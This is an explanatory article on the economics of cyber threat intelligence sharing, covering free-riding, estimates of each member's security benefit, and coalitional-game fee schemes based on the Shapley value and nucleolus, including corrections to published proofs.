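# Participation fees and coalition formation against free-riding in cyber threat intelligence sharing

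## Why organisations hold back threat intelligence

Cyber threat intelligence is information about attacks, attackers or vulnerabilities that helps another organisation protect itself. Banks, hospitals, utilities and software companies produce it while defending their own networks. Much of it would be just as useful to others, since attackers who break into one bank tend to try the same method on the next. The US government has encouraged companies to pool such information since 1998, but an organisation that receives intelligence without sharing any gets most of the protection and bears almost none of the cost. To correct this, economists and computer scientists have proposed charging a participation fee to those who benefit and rewarding those who contribute. Coalition theory would help to work out what to charge and which organisations would join.

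The simplest kind of threat intelligence is an indicator, a technical trace that suggests an attack. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives as examples the internet address of a server that controls infected machines, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file and the subject line of a fraudulent email. A firm can load these into its firewall or mail filter almost at once. Descriptions of attackers' methods take longer to write and to use, but they stay valid after the attackers change addresses. Details of a vulnerability, a software flaw that attackers can exploit, can help one reader fix the flaw and another use it in an attack.

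A sharing centre collects threat intelligence from its members and distributes it among them. The best-known type is the ISAC (information sharing and analysis center), which usually serves a single industry. Nineteen large technology companies announced one for their sector in January 2001. The finder is the organisation that holds a piece of intelligence and decides whether to share it. The security benefit is the expected loss a recipient avoids by receiving the intelligence in time. If attackers have a 2 per cent chance of exploiting a flaw, and an attack would cost the firm $500,000, a timely warning that removes the danger is worth $10,000.

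### What sharing costs the finder

Before an organisation shares a finding, an analyst has to confirm it, remove customers' personal data and put it in a format that other organisations' tools can read. Sharing can also mean admitting that attackers got in, or nearly did. A firm can ask the centre to leave its name off, but Johnson and colleagues point out that recipients then trust the item less and may be unable to tell whether two anonymous reports come from the same victim.

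Attackers may also see the intelligence that firms share. Security logs and scan results reveal what a firm's defences can detect, and an intruder who sees them can change approach. Sharing centres have leaked information before. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT, a US-government-sponsored centre for vulnerability reports. In January 2003 the security company NGSS accused CERT of passing its reports to third parties, including potential competitors, and broke off relations. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted the details of a flaw in a Sun Microsystems product to a public mailing list.

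An unscrupulous finder also forgoes income by sharing a vulnerability. Vakilinia and Sengupta note in *Fair and Private Rewarding in a Coalitional Game of Cybersecurity Information Sharing* that someone who discovers one can sell it on the black market. Legal risk is another reason to hold back. A 2015 statute gives American companies that share cyberattack data some protection from liability, but a stopgap measure keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the statute through 2035.

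Companies seem to have taken these costs seriously from the start. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, cite a 2002 survey of whom companies notified after a security incident. About 48 per cent of respondents answered "no one", and fewer than 10 per cent named an ISAC.

### The dilemma between two firms

In a hypothetical example, firms A and B each hold one item of intelligence that the other lacks. Receiving an item is worth $10,000 to either firm, and sharing one costs the firm that found it $4,000 in staff time and risk. The table gives each firm's net gain in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

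| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
| **A withholds** | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 10 by withholding and 6 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets nothing by withholding and loses 4 by sharing. A therefore does better by withholding whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both withhold and get nothing, although each would get 6 if both shared. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Vakilinia and Sengupta describe as the traditional way to model cybersecurity sharing.

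The table represents sharing as a single exchange between strangers. In practice, security staff at different companies know one another and trade favours, which is one reason some sharing happens anyway. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge these personal ties but consider them too unpredictable and short-lived to rely on.

If a firm must pay the finder 7 for each item it receives, a firm that shares alone earns 7 − 4 = 3 instead of losing 4, and the firm that only receives keeps 10 − 7 = 3. If both share, the payments cancel and each still gets 6. Sharing is now the better choice whatever the other firm does. A firm gets 6 rather than 3 if the other shares, and 3 rather than 0 if the other withholds. Any price between 4 and 10 gives the finder a reason to share and leaves the buyer better off. But the buyer pays only if the finder, or the sharing centre, can refuse the item to a firm that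 doesn't pay.

### Excludability and leakage

Economists call a good excludable if its supplier can keep non-payers from using it, as a cinema can with its seats. Whether one person's use leaves less for others is a separate question. A cinema seat holds only one person at a time, but a malicious address that one bank has blocked is no less useful to fifty others. Each extra recipient of threat intelligence adds benefit at little extra cost, so excluding anyone is wasteful, even where it is the only way to make people pay.

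Threat intelligence is only partly excludable. A sharing centre can restrict an item, at least for a while, by sending it only to members who have signed its terms, and the finder can attach a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code that tells recipients how far they may pass it on. The resulting protection is harder to limit to members. When they act on a warning, attackers have fewer ways to reach anyone, and Johnson and colleagues observe that this protects even organisations that never responded to the intelligence. For example, a software company that learns of a flaw through a sharing centre will normally issue the fix to all its customers, members or not.

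Leakage is the fraction of the members' benefit that outsiders receive without joining. If a shared item saves a member $10,000 and a comparable outsider $3,000, leakage is 0.3, and the outsider would pay at most $7,000 to join. Sharing can also harm outsiders, because attackers who find the members well defended may turn to weaker targets. Outsiders then have more reason to join.

### Four ways to free-ride

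Free-riding means benefiting from the intelligence others share without paying for it or contributing a matching amount. The term covers several behaviours, and a remedy for one can have no effect on another or make it worse.

Some organisations never join a sharing coalition and rely on intelligence that leaks from its members. Raising the participation fee puts no pressure on them, because they don't pay it, and may lead more organisations to stay out. Whether an organisation joins depends on how much better off it would be as a member, after paying the fee.

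Others join and only consume. Contributions can become lopsided, as in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free US federal service whose public feed is open to non-federal organisations that sign its terms. According to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), one private company supplied 89 per cent of the public collection in 2024. In 2022 a federal participant that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped taking part, and the yearly total fell from 9.9 million to 0.8 million. These figures are consistent with free-riding but do not establish it, since the dominant contributor is a security platform that passes on data from its many customers, while a small utility may see very little worth reporting. Although AIS is free, the number of non-federal participants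 also fell, from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024.

A member may instead contribute worthless material, such as expired addresses, items already public or alerts too vague to act on. Any rule that counts contributions encourages this. At AIS, DHS OIG (2022) found that participation had grown in 2019 and 2020 while the quality of the information had improved little. The volume of sharing was a poor measure of its value, though nobody has shown that AIS members padded their submissions on purpose.

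In the last and least visible form of free-riding, a member shares everything it finds but cuts its own security budget because other members' work now meets some of its security needs. It then finds less and has less to share. The first economic models of sharing centres dealt largely with this problem.

### Cutting security spending when others share

Gordon and colleagues consider two firms. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and shares a fraction θ₁ of what that spending teaches it; firm 2 spends x₂ and shares θ₂. Each firm chooses its spending to minimise its expected breach loss plus the spending itself. In the simplest version shared knowledge replaces own spending directly, so that firm 1 has the protection it would get from spending x₁ + θ₂x₂ alone. If firm 1 would spend x₁* without sharing, it now spends only the difference, x₁* − θ₂x₂. Firm 2 reasons in the same way, and solving the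 two conditions together gives

x₁ = (x₁* − θ₂x₂*) / (1 − θ₁θ₂),

with the matching formula for firm 2.

In one of the paper's examples, firm 1 spends 10 on security and firm 2 spends 8 when neither shares. If firm 1 shares a quarter of its information and firm 2 shares half, firm 1's spending falls to 6.86 (the paper prints 6.99, which does not fit its own formula) and firm 2's falls to 6.29. Firm 1 is exactly as safe as before, because its own 6.86 plus half of firm 2's 6.29 is 10. With the example's breach losses of 432 for firm 1 and 250 for firm 2, the firms' combined expected cost drops from 29.0 to 24.1. The lowest possible combined cost at these rates of sharing is 23.7, but firm 2 would have to spend 8.45, more than it would spend alone. Firm 2 has no reason to spend that much, since part of the gain would go to firm 1. In this example, the firms lose less than a tenth of the potential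 savings from sharing because they cut their security budgets.

The losses are much larger once each firm can choose how much to share. Suppose firm 1 stops sharing. Firm 2 has to go back to spending 8, half of which still benefits firm 1, so firm 1 can cut its own spending to 6, and its expected cost falls from 12.9 to 12.0. Firm 2 has the same incentive, so no arrangement in which both share is stable. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share at all, which returns them to costs of 16 and 13. Their model attaches no analyst time, embarrassment or risk of a leak to sharing. Firms withhold only because a partner that receives less must spend more, and so has more to pass on.

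A sharing centre cannot conclude from members' budget cuts alone that sharing has made anyone less safe. With another breach formula from the same paper and a loss of 100, a firm on its own spends 9 and has a 10 per cent chance of a breach. If its partner's shared spending amounts to 3, the firm spends 4 and the chance falls to 5 per cent. Under a different formula, the firm's spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56 and the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm's total cost falls in both cases.

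Gordon and colleagues suggest a remedy similar to later participation fees. The centre would charge each firm for the breach losses that other members actually suffer, less a fixed rebate equal to the losses expected when everyone shares fully and spends the right amount. Each firm would then bear the full consequences of its own choices, which gives it a strong reason to share. The scheme would be demanding to run, because the centre would have to verify each loss and know each member's chance of a breach at every level of spending.

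They deliberately model two firms that are not rivals, so neither firm's profits depend on whether the other suffers a breach. A firm that gains from a competitor's breach, they note, has an obvious further motive to keep quiet. Gal-Or and Ghose model competing firms and find, less obviously, that competition can encourage sharing.

In their model, two firms sell competing products. Each first decides how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then sets a price. Customers care about security, so a firm's sales rise with its own investment and with the useful information its rival shares. Its sales fall with its rival's investment and with the damage from leaks of the information it shares. When a firm shares information, its rival's product becomes more attractive. The rival then raises its price, which lets the first firm raise its own. Sharing therefore weakens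 price competition, and this benefits the firms more when their products are more interchangeable. When one firm shares or invests more, the other also does more of both, whereas in the 2003 model firms cut their security budgets.

This result depends on shared information raising customer demand. If it does not, neither firm shares. The result can also reverse when security costs grow with sales, as they do for a firm that pays an outside provider according to its size. Shared information then lowers the rival's cost on every unit sold, so the rival can afford to undercut, and both firms have less reason to share. Gal-Or and Ghose illustrate the demand effect with security vendors such as Symantec, whose customers are buying protection and may well notice who cooperates. A bank's customers rarely know whether it sends malware signatures to an ISAC, so the 2003 model seems the safer starting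 point for most sharing centres. Both papers find that firms that decide separately share less than would maximise their joint profits, and fall even further short of what would be best for society.

### From lone firms to coalitions

Both models are non-cooperative games. Each firm acts alone, no contract binds it, and the predicted outcome is an equilibrium, in which no firm gains by changing only its own choice. In a coalitional game, groups can make binding agreements and their members can pay one another, so the analysis covers how much each group could gain together and how it might divide that gain. A group's coalition value is the total benefit its members can secure by sharing among themselves. In the two-firm example, each firm alone has a value of 0, and the pair has a value of 2 × (10 − 4) = 12. With a third firm in the same position, each item helps two others and still costs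 its finder 4, so the value rises to 3 × (20 − 4) = 48. Vakilinia and Sengupta set up such a game with a trusted server that collects participation fees from the firms an item helps and offers the sum to the finder as a reward. They divide the total using established rules such as the Shapley value, which gives each player the average value it adds.

The dilemma disappears only because the model assumes a binding agreement. In practice, somebody has to enforce that agreement and know that an item is worth 10 to one firm and costs another 4. Models in this field often neglect such gaps in information. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to security, including threat-information sharing. They found that the models largely leave out the uncertainty defenders face, and they knew of hardly any use of the approach in practice.

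## Estimating what each member gains

To set a participation fee, a sharing centre needs to estimate each member's security benefit. The estimate usually starts with the chance of an attack multiplied by its cost. It then needs correcting, because members may already have the intelligence, receive it too late or fail to act on it, and because one member's defences affect another's losses.

### Probability times cost

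Vakilinia and Sengupta define firm i's benefit from learning of a vulnerability as

πᵢ = Pᵢ × Eᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the probability that attackers successfully exploit the flaw at that firm and Eᵢ is what this would cost the firm. Some of the inputs are the same for everyone. For one flaw in OpenSSH, a remote-login program, the public record gives the affected version, a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 and a warning that an attacker could read every file on the system. Each firm then has to judge how exposed its own copy is and what those files are worth.

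Suppose a hospital and a machine-parts manufacturer run the same flawed database program. The hospital's database is open to the internet and holds patient records. If the flaw has a 4 per cent chance of being exploited there, and an attack would cost the hospital $2 million, a warning is worth $80,000. The manufacturer's database is on an internal network and holds little besides parts lists. If the chance is 0.5 per cent and an attack would cost $400,000, the same warning is worth $2,000 to the manufacturer.

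The probability should cover only the period before the firm would have learned of the flaw anyway. If the software's maker is going to publish a fix in a month, only attacks during that month count. Firms have little data for estimating this probability. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) say in *The CTI Echo Chamber* that understanding of which attackers target which victims over the long term is fragmented because structured datasets are lacking.

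Vakilinia and Sengupta count Pᵢ × Eᵢ as a firm's benefit only if it patches before attackers strike, and they add the members' benefits to get the coalition's value. In their example, one firm finds a flaw and warns two others. The warning is worth 5 to one and 12 to the other, so the coalition's value is 17. Adding benefits works if each firm's benefit doesn't depend on what else it receives or on what the other firms do. In practice, overlap between shared items makes the total smaller, and dependence between firms makes it larger.

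### Overlap between items

Suppose a bank expects to lose $100,000 to phishing next year, and either of two feeds would let it block 60 per cent of the attempts. Each feed on its own is worth $60,000. If the feeds catch attempts independently, the second stops 60 per cent of the 40 per cent that the first misses. Together they block 84 per cent and save $84,000, much less than the $120,000 their separate values add up to. If both feeds list the same addresses, the second adds nothing.

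*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) found little overlap between real feeds. One of the researchers was an intern at a customer of two leading commercial vendors and so could study subscriptions that outsiders may not normally see. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, on average only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of the indicators for a group came from both vendors, depending on the type of indicator. Over five months of data on all attackers, 13 per cent of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second vendor's feed, and 1.3 per cent of the second's appeared in the first's. Less than 1 per cent of either vendor's indicators appeared in four large free feeds.

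Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, found a similar pattern in public sources. They collected about 6 million records from ten sources between 2014 and 2023, all in STIX, a standard machine-readable format for threat intelligence. Only 4 per cent of the data was duplicated across providers, but about 38 per cent was repeated within a single provider's output. Members paying a fee per record would therefore often pay twice for the same information.

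Low overlap means that an additional source usually brings new indicators, but it also suggests that every source misses many. If the two commercial vendors had found their indicators independently, the figures of 13 and 1.3 per cent would imply that the second vendor had found about 13 per cent of all indicators and the first about 1 per cent. The vendors watch different customers' networks, so independence is doubtful and the true coverage could be higher. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), which defined metrics for public and commercial feeds, also reported significant limitations in using them for their stated purposes. The public sources in Jin and colleagues' study averaged 2,063 distinct records a day, while the testing institute AV-TEST was recording more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily.

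Different indicators can also provide the same benefit. An attacker's web address and the fingerprint of its malicious file are separate entries, but blocking either may stop the same attack. Counting duplicate entries therefore understates the overlap in benefits, which is what matters for a fee.

A more useful measure is how much of the shared intelligence existing defences already have. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with over 4,000 members that published a free blocklist of malicious domains. Existing abuse-detection systems already covered 58.4 per cent of the domains when the coalition listed them, so 41.6 per cent were new. Of the domains related to COVID-19, which made up less than 4 per cent of the list, 74.9 per cent were new. The coalition mostly repackaged existing industry sources, and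 its automated quality check kept out many of the domains members submitted. A specialised sharing centre may therefore be worth more per item than a large general one, provided its filters let the specialised material through.

### Timing and action

Indicators lose value quickly. By one estimate, 54 per cent of malware samples are active for only 24 hours. In the comparison of commercial vendors, indicators that both vendors reported reached the slower vendor's feed an average of more than a month after the faster one's, though this estimate rests on only 44 indicators. Public sources were faster with malicious web addresses. Jin and colleagues found that providers shared about 72 per cent of them no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a widely used service for checking suspicious files and addresses. Malware signatures came much more slowly.

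VirusTotal's date only approximates the start of an attack. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, avoided this problem by creating the "threats" themselves. They sent 30 security vendors harmless programs that behaved suspiciously. Each program contacted a uniquely named web domain when run, so the researchers could see who had analysed it, who had passed the results on and when anyone had blocked the domain. Two-thirds of the vendors analysed the programs, but only 17 per cent shared the indicators they extracted, and only two of the 30 helped get a domain taken down. Vendors usually extracted the indicators within seconds but took hours or days to share them. Because of these delays, it took up to 20 per cent longer for someone to block or suspend a domain.

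Where intelligence did spread, it almost always led to some disruption of the supposed threat. That is encouraging, but security vendors have automated systems for this work, which a typical member of a sharing centre may lack. Much intelligence also needs an analyst. Jin and colleagues found that only 0.09 per cent of indicator records contained a rule that a detection system could apply automatically, and that more than half described the threat in ordinary prose.

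Analysts' time is scarce even at firms that can afford the best feeds. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals whose organisations bought commercial intelligence. The interviewees preferred small, carefully selected feeds because these wasted less of their analysts' time, and they worried little about the threats such feeds might miss. The price of a subscription is also a poor measure of its benefit. Leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, one interviewee had negotiated a price down to a tenth of the original, and buyers hardly considered cost when judging a feed.

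These studies measured what sources listed, when they listed it and whether blocking followed. The benefit formula depends on the breaches that recipients avoided, which are much harder to observe.

### Dependence between firms

A firm can gain from intelligence that it never receives. If half of the hospital's 4 per cent risk comes through the company that hosts its database, a patch by that company saves the hospital $40,000. A warning sent to the hospital itself is then worth only the remaining $40,000.

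Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana (2016), in *Shall we collaborate?*, model such links with functional dependency network analysis, a method for tracing how one supplier's failure affects those who rely on it. Each organisation or system i has a value Vᵢ between 0 and 1. An attack with impact D costs it

Vᵢ × D × (1 − Iᵢ),

where Iᵢ is its immunity to that attack, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. An organisation j that relies on i to the degree Bᵢⱼ loses

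Vⱼ × D × (1 − Iᵢ) × Bᵢⱼ.

The second formula includes the supplier's immunity but not the customer's. With typical values from the paper (V = 0.8, D = 0.4 and B = 0.5), an unprepared supplier loses 0.32 in an attack and each customer loses 0.16. If the supplier has three customers, a warning that makes it immune saves 0.32 + 3 × 0.16 = 0.80, two and a half times the supplier's own benefit. Warning only the customers would save nothing from this attack, because they would still lose the supplier's service.

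The researchers simulated a network of 50 such organisations over 200 rounds of attacks. Attackers chose targets at random, favoured organisations that relied on many others, or favoured organisations that many others relied on. When victims shared what they had learned with everyone, the network's average value was 64, 33 and 32 per cent higher, respectively, than without sharing. When victims shared only with the organisations they depended on, it was 10, 7 and 3 per cent higher.

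The advantage of sharing with everyone partly reflects the simulation's set-up. There were only ten kinds of attack, and a single warning gave permanent, complete immunity, so each attack had to be reported just once to protect the whole network. Real attackers change their methods, and the benefit of each warning fades. A finding more likely to apply outside the simulation is that organisations that gained nothing from sharing usually sent out more useful items than they received, so what a member receives is a poor guide to what it supplies. Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues suggest that these organisations were often the first to meet a new attack, and that extra payments could keep them contributing.

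In that model a customer cannot defend itself against a supplier's failure, but in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) it can pay to do so. Firm i can pay θᵢ to remove the risks in its own operations and ξⱼᵢ to guard the incoming link from partner j. If it leaves any gap, it faces an expected penalty of Lᵢ. A firm that acts alone and cannot see its partners' defences assumes that none of them is secure. It therefore either accepts the expected penalty or pays to fix its own systems and guard every incoming link, whichever costs less. Firms that secure themselves together do not need to guard the links between them.

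In one of the paper's examples, each firm can fix its own systems for 2. Firm 1 faces a penalty of 6 and would pay 2 to guard against firm 2. Firm 2 faces a penalty of 1 and would pay 1 to guard against firm 1. Acting alone, firm 1 spends 4 to secure itself, while firm 2 accepts the penalty of 1 because full security would cost it 3. The total is 5. If both fix their systems, neither has to guard against the other, and the total falls to 4. Firm 2's fix costs 2 and is worth 3 in total, 1 to firm 2 and 2 to firm 1. A formula that counted only firm 2's own losses would value the fix at 1. Firm 2 will not spend 2 to save 1 unless firm 1 pays at least half.

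Together, the two models imply that a supplier's fix is worth either the customer's expected knock-on loss or the cost of guarding against it, whichever is smaller. If no safeguard exists, as Garrido-Pelaz and colleagues assume, the customer gains the full avoided loss.

What a firm gains by joining also depends on how much it can see of other firms' defences without joining. Suppose two firms each face a penalty of 10, can fix their systems for 2 and can guard the link between them for 1. If neither can see the other's defences, each pays 3, and cooperating cuts the total from 6 to 4. If each can see that the other is secure, neither guards the link, so they pay a total of 4 without an agreement and would save nothing by making one.

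Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan prove that when costs and defences are private, the firms can always divide the total cost so that no subgroup would pay less by leaving. The proof relies on submodularity, meaning that adding a firm raises a large coalition's cost by no more than it raises the cost of a smaller coalition within it. When the information is public, a firm may do better by staying out and relying on its partners' visible security, and a coalition of all the firms can break up.

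Even a stable division may be awkward to carry out, because it can require payments between firms that have no dealings with each other. The researchers used 50 real alliance networks from food manufacturing, with simulated costs, to look for a stable division that needed payments only between direct partners. Their method found one in 56.7 per cent of the runs, but in no more than 4 per cent for two groups of six firms that were all linked to one another. The model also assumes that the network doesn't change and that risk is almost certain to pass between unsecured partners. The second assumption exaggerates the gain from a partner's fix when threats spread only occasionally.

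### A usable estimate and its error

A sharing centre can combine these corrections by multiplying Pᵢ × Eᵢ by three fractions: the chance that the item is new to the member, the share of the danger still ahead when the item arrives, and the share of that remaining danger the member will remove. The table applies this calculation to the hospital. The low and high chances of novelty are close to the COVID-19 coalition's figures of 41.6 and 74.9 per cent. The other inputs are illustrative, and a centre would replace them with figures from its own records of how quickly members received and acted on earlier warnings.

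| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exploitation | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Cost if exploited | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Chance the item is new | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Danger still ahead on arrival | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Share of it removed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| **Benefit** | **$2,400** | **$24,000** | **$205,200** |

The central estimate is less than a third of the original $80,000. The centre should then subtract the cost of dealing with the warning and add any savings to firms that depend on the hospital, recorded as those firms' benefits. If a supplier's patch has already removed part of the risk, the centre should start with a lower chance of exploitation. For an annual fee, the centre cannot add up the benefits of a year's items, because many of them protect against the same attacks. The total cannot exceed what the member would expect to lose in a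 year without the items.

The five inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about three either way (the square root of the sum of the squared errors, on a logarithmic scale). That puts the hospital's benefit between $8,000 and $72,000 before handling costs. The range assumes that members answer honestly, but they have a reason to understate their benefit when the fee depends on it. An error common to all members, such as overrating the flaw's severity, changes the total but barely changes each member's share. An error about a single firm changes the shares as well.

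For the manufacturer, the same three fractions reduce the benefit from $2,000 to $600, with a range of $200 to $1,800. If checking the warning and installing the patch costs $1,000, the centre cannot tell whether the manufacturer gains anything.

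## Setting fees and rewards from each member's benefit

Once a sharing centre has estimated what an item is worth to each member, it has to decide how much of that benefit to charge and how much to pay the finder. In *A coalitional game theory approach for cybersecurity information sharing* (2017), Vakilinia and Sengupta introduced a scheme that charges each firm half of its benefit and gives the finder everything the firms pay. Their 2019 journal version added a way to keep each firm's fee secret. Charging half is defensible when sharing costs the finder little. If sharing costs the finder more than half of what the item is worth to the others, the reward doesn't cover that cost, so the finder won't share and the centre has to calculate fees and rewards differently.

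### How the scheme works

Organisations register with the trusted server that runs the scheme, prove who they are and tell it which systems they use. A member that finds a vulnerability submits the details to the server, which verifies the flaw. The server then calculates how much the information would benefit each other member and sets that member's participation fee accordingly. The finder decides whether to share the information in return for the total of these fees. A firm that doesn't run the flawed software pays nothing because the warning doesn't benefit it.

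At the end of a cycle, such as a year, the server settles each firm's account. If xᵢₖ is what firm i pays for item k and rᵢₖ is the reward it receives for it, the firm owes

fᵢ = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − rᵢₖ).

If the result is negative, the server pays the firm.

In Vakilinia and Sengupta's example, firm A's warning is worth 5 to firm B and 12 to firm C. B pays 2.5, C pays 6 and A receives 8.5. Later that year C finds another flaw, worth 8 to A and 4 to B, so A pays 4, B pays 2 and C receives 6. At the year's end A collects a net 4.5, B pays 4.5 because it found nothing, and C's fees and rewards cancel out.

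The accounts always sum to zero, because the members are the only source of money and the rewards use all of it. The server's running costs therefore need separate funding.

As in the earlier two-firm example, the reward must exceed the finder's cost of sharing, and each fee must be less than the recipient's benefit. Charging half the estimated benefit keeps the fee below the true benefit only if the estimate is roughly right. The hospital in the earlier example had a central estimate of $24,000, so it would pay $12,000. If its true benefit were $8,000, the bottom of its range, it would lose $4,000 on the item.

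The scheme also treats the finder as indifferent to who receives its intelligence. For *Share and benefit*, Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2025) interviewed 15 security professionals and found that organisations prefer to share with recipients they know. So each unfamiliar recipient makes sharing less attractive to some finders.

### Which fees the members would accept

To justify charging half, Vakilinia and Sengupta treat each item as a coalitional game. A coalition that includes the finder is worth the combined benefit of its other members, and any other coalition is worth zero because nobody in it has the information. The finder's own benefit doesn't count, because the finder can patch its own systems whether or not it shares. In the example, where A is the finder, A and B together are worth 5, A and C are worth 12, and all three are worth 17.

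The core is the set of divisions of the total benefit that no subgroup could improve on by leaving together. Write g for what each firm gains after fees and rewards. A division is in the core if

- g_A + g_B + g_C = 17,
- g_A + g_B ≥ 5 and g_A + g_C ≥ 12,
- no firm's gain is negative.

If A and C together must get at least 12 of the 17, B can get at most 5. By the same reasoning, C can get at most 12. The core therefore contains every division in which B keeps between 0 and 5, C keeps between 0 and 12, and A receives the rest. B's fee can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 5, and C's anywhere from 0 to 12.

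That restriction is so weak that it allows fees of zero, at which B and C free-ride completely and A gets no reward. A cannot do better by leaving, because in this game it earns nothing alone either. A set of fees can therefore be in the core without deterring free-riding. The scheme deters free-riding because the server can refuse the item to a firm that won't pay. The game builds in this power by giving every outsider a value of zero, which ignores leakage.

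Vakilinia and Sengupta call a scheme "stable", in their own sense of the word, if the reward rises with the benefit to other firms and each fee depends on the payer's benefit. A fee of 10 per cent of each payer's benefit would qualify, though the reward might be too small to persuade the finder to share.

### Why each firm pays half

The Shapley value selects one division by giving each player the average amount it adds on joining the coalition, taken over every order in which the players could join. The three firms can join in six orders.

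| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **8.5** | **2.5** | **6** |

B keeps 2.5 of its benefit of 5 and so pays 2.5, and C keeps 6 of its 12 and pays 6.

Each firm gets half the value of the pairs it belongs to because the game is a sum of two-player games. Here, the game between A and B is worth 5 and the game between A and C is worth 12. Neither A nor B can produce the 5 alone, so whichever joins second adds all of it. Each joins second in half of the orders, so each gets 2.5. The same argument splits the 12 into 6 and 6. The Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, so A gets 2.5 + 6 = 8.5. Adding a fourth firm would only add another two-player game, so the share would still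 be half. Vakilinia and Sengupta reach the same result by counting the coalitions of each size. Their count is correct but takes longer.

The mathematics predates its use in security. Brânzei, Tijs and Timmer (2000), in *Cones of Games arising from Market Entry Problems*, studied an entrepreneur who consults informants about which markets to enter. The game has the same form, but with one buyer of information and many sellers instead of one seller and many buyers. If only one informant knows about each market, the entrepreneur keeps half of the total gain and each informant receives half of what its knowledge adds. Brânzei and colleagues took the equal split from a 1996 theorem that came out of work on telecommunications problems, such as providing telephone calls on aircraft.

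The half rule is convenient for a sharing centre because a firm's fee depends only on its own benefit. The server can quote B a fee of 2.5 without any information about C. If more firms turn out to be affected, the reward rises and the fees already quoted stay the same. However, the reward doesn't depend on effort, so a finder that spent months on an investigation receives the same amount as one that came across the flaw by accident.

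### The nucleolus and the published proofs

Another possible division is the nucleolus, which makes the largest excess of any subgroup as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. A subgroup's excess is its coalition value minus what its members receive, which is what they would gain by leaving together.

Vakilinia and Sengupta correctly state that the nucleolus and the Shapley value coincide in their game, but their proof is wrong. They set every subgroup's excess to zero under the half rule, but A and B have a coalition value of 5 and receive 8.5 + 2.5 = 11, so their excess is −6. They mistakenly credit the finder with only half of the benefits inside the subgroup, 2.5 here, when it receives half of every member's benefit.

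A direct calculation confirms the result. B alone has an excess of −g_B. A and C together receive 17 − g_B and could get 12 without B, so their excess is g_B − 5. Giving B more lowers B's excess and raises that of A and C, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at g_B = 2.5. The same comparison for C gives 6. The two remaining subgroups, A alone and B with C, then each have an excess of −8.5, which is too low to affect the result.

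For any number of firms, the conclusion follows from the theory of big-boss games, in which no coalition has any value without one particular player. *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players* (Guardiola and Meca, 2025) gives the full definition, which also requires that enlarging a coalition never lowers its value and that any group of the other players together adds at least the sum of what each would add by joining last. The nucleolus gives each of these other players half of what it would add by joining last, which for a recipient of threat intelligence is half of its benefit. The paper also restates Muto and colleagues' 1988 theorem that, in a big-boss game, the Shapley value equals the nucleolus exactly when the game is convex. Vakilinia and Sengupta note that their game is a big-boss game but don't use the theorem.

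A game is convex if the amount a player adds never falls as the coalition it joins grows. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Computing the Nucleolus* (2025) gives this definition and Shapley's 1971 result that a convex game has a non-empty core with the Shapley value inside it. The sharing game is convex by this definition alone. A recipient adds nothing before the finder joins and its full benefit afterwards, and the finder adds the combined benefit of the firms already there, so neither amount falls as the coalition grows. Vakilinia and Sengupta's proof of convexity instead relies on the false assumption that two coalitions combined are always worth the sum of their separate values. For example, A and B together are worth 5 and C alone is worth 0, but all three together are worth 17.

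They also equate the absence of any reason to leave with superadditivity, meaning that separate coalitions never lose value by merging. But members can have a reason to leave even when a game is superadditive. Suppose any two of three firms could secure 12 together, and all three could also secure 12. Merging never lowers the total, but however the three firms divide 12, some pair gets 8 or less and could get 12 by leaving, so the core of this game is empty. Convexity rules this out in the fee scheme.

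### When sharing is costly

Vakilinia and Sengupta define a sharing cost but leave it out of the coalition value. Suppose sharing the warning costs A 10. The warning is worth 17 to the others, so sharing it would leave the three firms 7 better off in total. Under the half rule, A would receive 8.5 and lose 1.5 overall, so it withholds the warning and no firm benefits. The same happens to every item whose sharing cost is between half of its total benefit and all of it.

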